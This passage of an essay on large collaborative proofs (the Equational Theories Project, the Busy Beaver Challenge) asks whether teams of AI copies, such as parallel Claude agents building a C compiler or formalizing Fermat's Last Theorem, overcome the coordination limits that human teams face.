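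False implications were harder to settle. Programs could look for counterexamples among small multiplication tables, or among formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by with different values of a and b. But about 820 of the false implications hold in every finite magma and fail only in infinite ones, so no search of finite tables could refute them.

### Sharing the work

Contributors mostly divided the project by method. One person might develop a kind of counterexample and test it on all the unanswered questions, while another worked on a different kind. Pursuing several methods in parallel took little extra effort, and one method could settle questions that another had missed.

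The organizers posted tasks on a public board. Contributors claimed a task by leaving a comment, and a script made sure only one person held it at a time. When they finished, they submitted a Lean file. A server ran Lean and several other checks, people reviewed the file, and the organizers added it to the shared collection. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked all the claims by hand, which took a lot of time.

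Polymath's moderators had to read contributions and fit them together, which Bolan and colleagues thought was clearly unworkable for millions of statements. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so a reviewer didn't have to follow the argument to know that it was correct. Other contributors could use the result without understanding its proof or knowing anything about its author. Gowers had asked the first Polymath participants for results that others could use this way, but they had no software to guarantee that the results were correct.

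The reviewers still had some work to do. Contributors sometimes used Lean extensions that the shared collection didn't include, and someone had to translate their proofs. The organizers also used extra software to check that no proof relied on an unapproved assumption.

Lean checked only the roughly 600,000 direct results, because processing all 22 million answers as separate theorems would have taken too long. Ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest, so anyone who relies on the full list has to trust those programs as well, although the rules they apply are simple.

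### The last two dozen

Perhaps two dozen refutations, or about one question in a million, needed special constructions. The hardest was the proof that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took several months. Several contributors wrote the Lean version, which has just over 4,000 lines. They combined several of the project's methods and repeatedly revised an outline in ordinary mathematical language while they wrote the formal proof.

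One method that helped with hard cases builds an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time. The difficulty is choosing rules for the entries so that the table never reaches a point where every possible next entry would break the law. A program can apply such rules, but finding them for a difficult pair of laws may take a new idea. The project answered its last question about magmas in general on 14 April 2025, nearly seven months after it began.

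The contributors had also decided to answer the same questions for finite magmas only. By December 2024 they had one case left, apart from its mirror image:

- Law 677: x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y))
- Law 255: x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x

Participants in the Equational Theories Project had an infinite magma that obeys law 677 and breaks law 255, but they did not know whether a finite one exists. *FINITE* (Tao, 2024), a discussion thread on the project's forum, records their work on this question. On 7 December Jose Brox posted an automated proof that law 677 implies law 255 under an extra assumption. That afternoon Tao wrote that a human-readable version of the proof might show what a counterexample would look like. Within an hour Matthew Bolan had identified the main step, and six minutes later Tao posted a simpler argument that needed a weaker assumption.

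Tao's argument uses the fact that in a finite magma obeying law 677, y ◇ a = y ◇ b implies a = b. If some y satisfies y ◇ x = x, law 677 becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)), and since x is also y ◇ x, canceling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Replacing y with x in law 677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Equating these two expressions for x and canceling x twice on the left gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x, so law 255 holds for x. A finite counterexample must therefore contain an element x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

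This was much more like the first Polymath project than like claiming tasks from a board, because each message depended on the one before. More people could share the search for a finite counterexample. Over the following year, contributors built a program and a shared database for it, and by early 2026 they had examples of law 677 with 57, 69, 96 and 166 elements, none of which violated law 255. In March 2026, *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* still listed the question as undetermined.

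### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The *Busy Beaver Challenge*, which Tristan Stérin started in 2022, also had a huge number of easy cases and a few hard ones. Each case was a *Turing machine*, a very simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A machine with five states and two symbols has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

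Some of these machines halt when they start on a blank tape, and others run forever. BB(5) is the largest number of steps that any five-state machine takes before halting. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that no other machine runs longer before halting, the participants had to prove that every machine still running after that many steps will never halt. No program can decide this for all Turing machines, so they had to find methods that worked for the five-state ones.

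There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the ten rules, but most of them produce machines that behave the same way as others. If a machine's first rule sends it right along the blank tape forever, the other nine rules are never used, so the 794 billion machines that share that first rule can be treated as one. A method from the 1960s avoids this repetition by filling in a rule only when the machine reaches it. It also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. That left 181,385,789 machines.

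The participants wrote *deciders*, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts and give up if they can't. The simplest looks for loops. If a machine returns to exactly the same situation, or to the same pattern farther along the tape, it will repeat itself forever. Most of the others look for a set of situations that includes the starting one and that the machine can't halt in or leave.

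The project's paper, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* by Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), records how many machines each method settled and credits the contributors, several of whom used only online names.

| Method | Machines settled | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 175,373,810 | mxdys |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 | Nathan Fenner, Georgi Georgiev, savask, mxdys |
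| Repeated Word List | 6,577 | mxdys |
| Finite Automata Reduction | 23 | Justin Blanchard, Mateusz Naściszewski, Konrad Deka |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | 17 | Iijil |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 | Not credited separately |
| Matching it to a machine already solved | 24 | Not credited separately |
| Individual proofs | 13 | Shawn Ligocki, Maja Kądziołka and seven others |

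The first two methods settled all but 6,837 of the machines. The last 13 needed individual proofs, which people usually produced in stages. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps. Pavel Kropitz and Ligocki discovered this with a faster kind of simulation, Ligocki analyzed it further, and Kądziołka wrote a formal proof. She and Jason Yuen provided the formal proofs for 12 of the 13 machines.

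Skelet #17 was the last machine to be resolved. A participant called savask drafted a description of its behavior, and Chris Xu proved in a separate paper that it never halts. Then mxdys wrote a different proof, almost 7,000 lines long, for the proof assistant Coq.

In the spring of 2024, mxdys released a single Coq proof that generated all 181 million machines, ran the deciders and included the individual proofs. Most of the group had thought Coq would be too slow to generate the machines. The proof took about 13 hours to run on an ordinary laptop, and later improvements reduced this to 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

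One person, mxdys, whose real name the paper does not give, combined the work of the whole project, and also improved existing deciders and introduced new ones. Blanchard and colleagues write that the project might have reached the same value without mxdys, but with a much more complicated proof. They had been working toward a less automatic method, in which a second person reproduced each decider and somebody wrote an ordinary proof that it worked.

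About 400 people posted some 135,000 messages on the Busy Beaver Challenge's chat server, but the paper names only 19 authors. Individuals or small groups usually made discoveries on their own and then shared them. They wrote deciders in at least ten programming languages or proof systems, which was possible because each decider took a machine and returned one of three answers: it halts, it doesn't, or unknown.

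### What checking changed

Formal checking gave other people a way to verify results, which Georgiev's earlier work had lacked. In 2003, working alone, he released a program that he said settled all but 43 of the five-state machines. All 13 machines that later needed individual proofs were among those 43 or among others he said he had solved by hand. He had therefore found nearly all the hard cases two decades before the Coq proof. But his program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, so other people had no good way to check its results.

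Nobody has to trust mxdys in the same way, because someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that defines the machines and states the theorem. This is much less than Kowalski had to read, though the proof covers far more cases. Two Coq specialists, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, reviewed the proof and made sure that it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

Someone still has to read those 121 lines, because a proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe the intended problem. Small mismatches between the two can easily occur. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (Le Floch, 2026), a follow-up to the Equational Theories Project, describes an early bug in which a script gave a number to an equation that wasn't on the list. A person has to notice such errors, since Lean will accept a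 true theorem even if it is about the wrong equation.

Le Floch's project also shows that a problem of this kind may need very few people once the methods exist. He studied 653 laws for associative operations and all their combinations. With some early help from Brox, he found that the combinations reduce to 456 different theories. Scripts generated most of the Lean code, but he still had to decide how to number the laws, choose one representative for each theory and organize the search. Associative operations are much easier to handle than magmas in general, and he could build on the earlier project's work, so this doesn't show that one person could have replaced its fifty contributors.

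Checking didn't make suitable problems easier to find either. Quanta Magazine reports that when Gowers proposed Polymath in 2009, Tao commented that the key was to find problems that would generate simpler ones. The Equational Theories Project's organizers chose their problem partly because it suited a crowd with computers. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, reports that people still chose the targets even when AI agents wrote the proofs and Lean checked them.

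Keeping track of the work was also difficult. The Busy Beaver Challenge needed volunteers to maintain its shared knowledge, just as open-source software needs maintainers. Many newcomers said the disorganized discussions overwhelmed them. They could use Coq to check whether a proof was correct, but not to find out which machine to study or whether somebody else had already tried the same idea.

Developing new methods remained the hardest part of the work. For six-state machines, the same approach gives about 33 billion cases. By September 2025, the deciders and about 2,000 individual proofs had settled more than 99.99999 percent of them, leaving about 1,214. BB(6) will remain unknown until someone settles those too.

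Deciding whether Antihydra, one of the remaining machines, ever halts is equivalent to solving a problem about whole numbers. The problem starts with the number 8. If the current number x is even, it is replaced with 3x/2, and if it is odd, with (3x − 1)/2. The machine runs forever if the count of odd numbers never exceeds twice the count of even ones. A rough probability calculation suggests that it almost certainly never will, but Blanchard and colleagues expected a proof to be very hard because the problem resembles the unsolved Collatz conjecture. Splitting the calculation among more people would let them follow Antihydra for longer, but running it for any finite number of steps can't prove that it never halts.

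## Whether teams of AI copies face the same limits

A company that runs an AI system could, with enough computing power, put 10,000 copies to work on Antihydra tomorrow, but nobody could hire 10,000 specialists in Turing machines. How much sooner the copies would finish than a single copy is part of an older argument about whether many copies of one AI could together do what no individual could.

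People cite human projects in this argument because large groups have often done things that no member could have done alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* suggests that the way human institutions form may help predict how systems of AIs will behave. It also says the analogy is limited. For example, human minds are hard to separate into modules, so people designing organizations have less freedom than people designing AI systems.

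### More minds or better ones

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to surpass human intelligence. It could think as people do but much faster, think better, or consist of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group in many fields. He called the last kind a *collective superintelligence*. Corporations come closest to it today, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, but Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful.

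Firms and academic communities solve problems by breaking them into parts that members can work on in parallel and verify separately, as the Lifeboat Foundation summarizes Bostrom's idea. A collective can improve by adding members or organizing them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his chapter. AI systems would have an advantage over people in both, because their owners could make as many copies as they liked, the copies could have the same goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

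The guide also raises a doubt about collectives, since a mind that ran ten times as fast as a person could do ten people's parts one after another without explaining anything to anyone. It would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one person. The guide's best counterexample is that people in a group know different things, which is less true of copies.

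Readers of the guide argued about whether science itself had scaled. One said he had measured a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold fall in significant advances per scientist between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb what its members produced. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Both explanations predict the same fall. AI copies that read quickly might overcome the absorption problem, but they would find the remaining discoveries just as hard.

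The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put more weight on the quality of each mind. His *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (2013) examines what a mind gains by investing in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and whether it can use those gains to improve itself again. One of his arguments, summarized in *New report*, is that our ancestors' brains kept growing, which is evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved.

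If that is right, more minds would be a poor substitute for better ones, because a better design makes all of a mind's hardware more useful, while copying a mediocre design a thousand times only adds hardware. But the parts of a brain are connected far more closely than separate minds are, so brain size is only indirect evidence about teams. Kasparov's win over the online team in the chess match that Nielsen admired gives Yudkowsky's side a little more support.

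Bostrom's account fits work that somebody already knows how to divide, such as de Prony's additions or the bombe runs. Yudkowsky's account fits the search for an approach, where Tutte's test did more than hundreds of extra machines could have. So it matters which obstacles in human projects came from the people and which came from the work.

### Obstacles of people and obstacles of tasks

*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues, 2025) points out that groups have more information, memory and processing power than individuals, but also have to coordinate and cooperate. AI copies with the same goals should find it easier to cooperate. They might still struggle to coordinate, because how hard that is depends on how the parts of the work affect each other.

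| Obstacle | Human example | Likely effect on AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Hanford's builders had to replace their whole workforce every five months | Small, given enough computing power |
| Training | Brooks's newcomers took up an experienced programmer's time | Smaller, but each copy must still learn the project |
| Trust | Torvalds relied on maintainers he knew | Smaller, since copies have much the same strengths and faults |
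| Credit | Young mathematicians risked their careers on collective papers | Probably none |
| Slow reading | The search for the first Polymath proof produced 170,000 words of comments | Smaller, until there is too much for one copy to take in |
| Unknown approach | Polymath5 lacked a theorem that nobody had yet proved | About the same |
| Interdependence | Two Los Alamos divisions kept upsetting each other's plans | About the same |
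| Consistent decisions | One new kernel interface meant changing thousands of places | About the same |
| Shared blind spots | Blanch's computers made the same mistakes when they used the same method | Larger |
| Loss of varied expertise | Sutherland recognized a part of Polymath8 that suited his skills | Uncertain |

The first five obstacles come mainly from human limits, and the next three mainly from the task. The last two could be worse for AI copies than for people.

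Adding checkers can help much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, three checkers will all miss the same error only 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are errors that no copy of that system can see. Three copies together will then miss about 5 percent of errors, and so will a thousand. Blanch dealt with shared blind spots by adding a different kind of check rather than more people.

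The loss of varied expertise may be less serious. An AI trained on much of what people have written may know more fields than any group of mathematicians on a blog. Its owner can also tell different copies to try different approaches, as Groves had his uranium plants use different methods. But the copies may agree too readily on which approaches look hopeless, as Bletchley's other codebreakers apparently did about naval Enigma before Turing took it up.

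### Dividing a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of single and multiple agents. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. The researchers compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers without comparing them. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator, *decentralized* teams discussed the task among themselves, and *hybrid* teams had both a coordinator and discussion.

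Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total number of reasoning steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer steps. This table shows average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | About 55%, independent |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | About 21%, independent |
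| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | About 56%, independent |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralized |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news, another a company's filings, and a third could study its operations. The coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and usually didn't examine any of it in enough depth. Centralized teams succeeded 81 percent more often than single agents.

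In the Minecraft tasks, agents crafted objects from materials, and each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

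Some of the loss came from dividing a job that should have been kept whole. A coordinator free to give the whole job to one agent could have avoided most of that loss. The result shows that a team can do worse than one of its members when it has to split a sequential task, but a well-run team wouldn't have to split it.

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average. The small differences are unreliable, especially for software fixes, where each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design. On those fixes, the best team fell short by about two tasks out of 160.

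Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. This is a loose rule, since decentralized teams improved on a single agent that already completed 63 percent of the office tasks, while the best teams barely improved on one that completed 34 percent of the command-line tasks. The full statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to, although it correctly predicted the best design in 87 percent of those cases.

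Teams in the study failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. The study also reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The independent teams had no chance to vote or compare answers, so their results are a poor guide to what separate copies could do if their answers were checked well at the end.

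The fixed budget limits how far the study's results apply to thousands of copies, because adding copies usually adds computing power too. The teams also had at most four agents, and the models are much weaker than those available now. Better models could make it easier to divide work, but they could also finish more tasks alone.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams on application development and measured how many *tokens*, or small pieces of text, the agents processed. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

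Brooks's count of pairs would produce a similar curve. If a job takes W tokens of work and each pair of agents spends c tokens on coordination, then

tokens per agent = W/n + c(n − 1)/2.

If c is about 3 percent of W, this is lowest at n = 8. But eight agents form 28 pairs that have to coordinate, so the team uses nearly twice as many tokens as one agent would. Eight is not necessarily the best size, since someone in a hurry might want more agents and someone short of money might want only one. Companies face the same choice, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes using research on how firms grow to judge whether an extra agent is worth its cost.

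### Sixteen agents and one bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, describes a much larger job. Sixteen copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel.

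Carlini gave the team no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, and if two agents claimed the same one, the software made the second choose another. Agents then merged their changes into a shared copy of the code. This worked easily at first because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of them, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source program.

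Sixteen AI agents trying to build the Linux kernel made no more progress than one would have. Building the kernel was a single task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved the problem by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the test could move some of the randomly selected files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. Later, the agents also had to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

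The new test played the same role as the clicks in Simon's safe, because it let the agents confirm one part of the compiler's output before the rest worked. The agents already had the skill to fix the bugs, but they couldn't divide the work until Carlini found a way to separate one bug from another. The method depended on a finished compiler to compare with, and a team trying to prove a new theorem has no finished proof to consult.

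This doesn't show that an AI could not have thought of the test, because none of the agents had the job of organizing the others and they could communicate only through the shared files. The episode isn't clear evidence of a shared blind spot either, since 16 human programmers would have met the same bug first. But people would probably have noticed the duplication and talked about it.

The agents still had to learn the project, because every session began with no memory of it. They kept notes for their successors and spent a lot of time working out the state of the work. On average, a session read about a million tokens and wrote 70,000. Copies read much faster than people, but someone still had to decide what they should read. Carlini had to keep test reports short because irrelevant output made the agents less effective.

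Keeping decisions consistent was difficult too. Agents often wrote new code for something the compiler could already do, so Carlini assigned one of them to merge duplicates. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter tests. The compiler still produced inefficient code and relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some processors. He tried hard to fix these problems but only partly succeeded.

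Carlini says that he put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He had also specified parts of the compiler's design. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, was generally impressed by the result, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Lattner concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over implementation.

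### A map of Fermat's Last Theorem

By September dozens of agents had finished a far larger job with less human help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 theorems a day.

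Andrew Wiles had found the approach in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to put the theorem into Lean, explains in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that Claude followed three other mathematicians' 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The agents still had to develop in Lean several advanced theories that the argument relies on. But they knew from the 1995 account which results they needed and in roughly what order, so people had already done much of the integrator's work.

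As the project grew during the agents' first attempts, they lost track of its overall state and found it harder to work together, according to *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. Those attempts supplied only about 7 percent of the finished code, not counting boilerplate.

The researchers then moved the agents to a platform called Prove2Me, which lays out a proof as a map of theorems and their dependencies. An agent could see from the map what the others had proved, what was missing and which theorems were ready to work on. The platform stored each statement separately from its proof, with a description in ordinary language, so agents could find and use a theorem without reading its proof.

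This is close to the "proof-discovery tree" that Gowers imagined in 2009. It also suggests that AI teams, like human ones, can lose sight of the whole. Dozens of copies of a very capable system did, and they recovered when they got a better interface rather than more members.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, later had 1,000 agents produce a formal proof of the same theorem using general tools and a shared database. So a specialized platform like Prove2Me wasn't essential, at least for a newer model, and a thousand agents could work on one proof without interfering with each other so much that they failed. Dozens of agents had already formally proved the theorem, however, so the second run doesn't show that the proof needed a thousand.

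### Who integrated the Riemann proof

Neither the compiler nor the Fermat project had to find a new approach, but the *Riemann hypothesis*, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from the standard estimate, did require one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes what happened when a staff member simply asked Claude to make a serious attempt to prove it. Claude didn't find a proof, but it made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many points called zeros, and Claude raised the share known to obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

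On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how they worked. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then made dozens of surprising contributions, including the length of a chain of constructions that the proof needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

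The timeline in his announcement runs 41 days, from an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Somebody had to see that a rival company's result could be a starting point, much as Stroinski did for the Erdős problem.

Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone and that Alpöge's guidance over several months was essential. The failed attempt in August gives this some support because it is the closest thing to a trial without a guide. But the October argument did not exist yet, and the model and the amount of computing may also have been different. A fair test would give the same model the same starting material and computing power without Alpöge's guidance.

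Alpöge's role also differed from that of earlier integrators such as Kowalski and Tao, who had to understand the arguments they checked or joined. He published the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics it uses. The proof was about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and Lean's community confirmed it the next day. So he could choose the direction and leave much of the joining to Claude and the checking to Lean.

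AI has also done some of an integrator's work in other proofs. OpenAI's bound of 186 on prime gaps came from a combination of results much like one that the Polymath8 participants had tried and failed to make, so it is risky to assume that the integrator must be a person. But this doesn't show that many ordinary minds can replace one very good one, because a single capable model might have made the connection by itself.

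Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many copies of Claude worked on the Riemann proof at once or how they shared the work. Alpöge's published account describes what he and Claude contributed, but doesn't include these details. He also has not disclosed how much of the company's computing power he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The proof would support Bostrom's view of large groups if thousands of copies tried different ideas and one succeeded, but it would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view if most of the ideas came from one long conversation.
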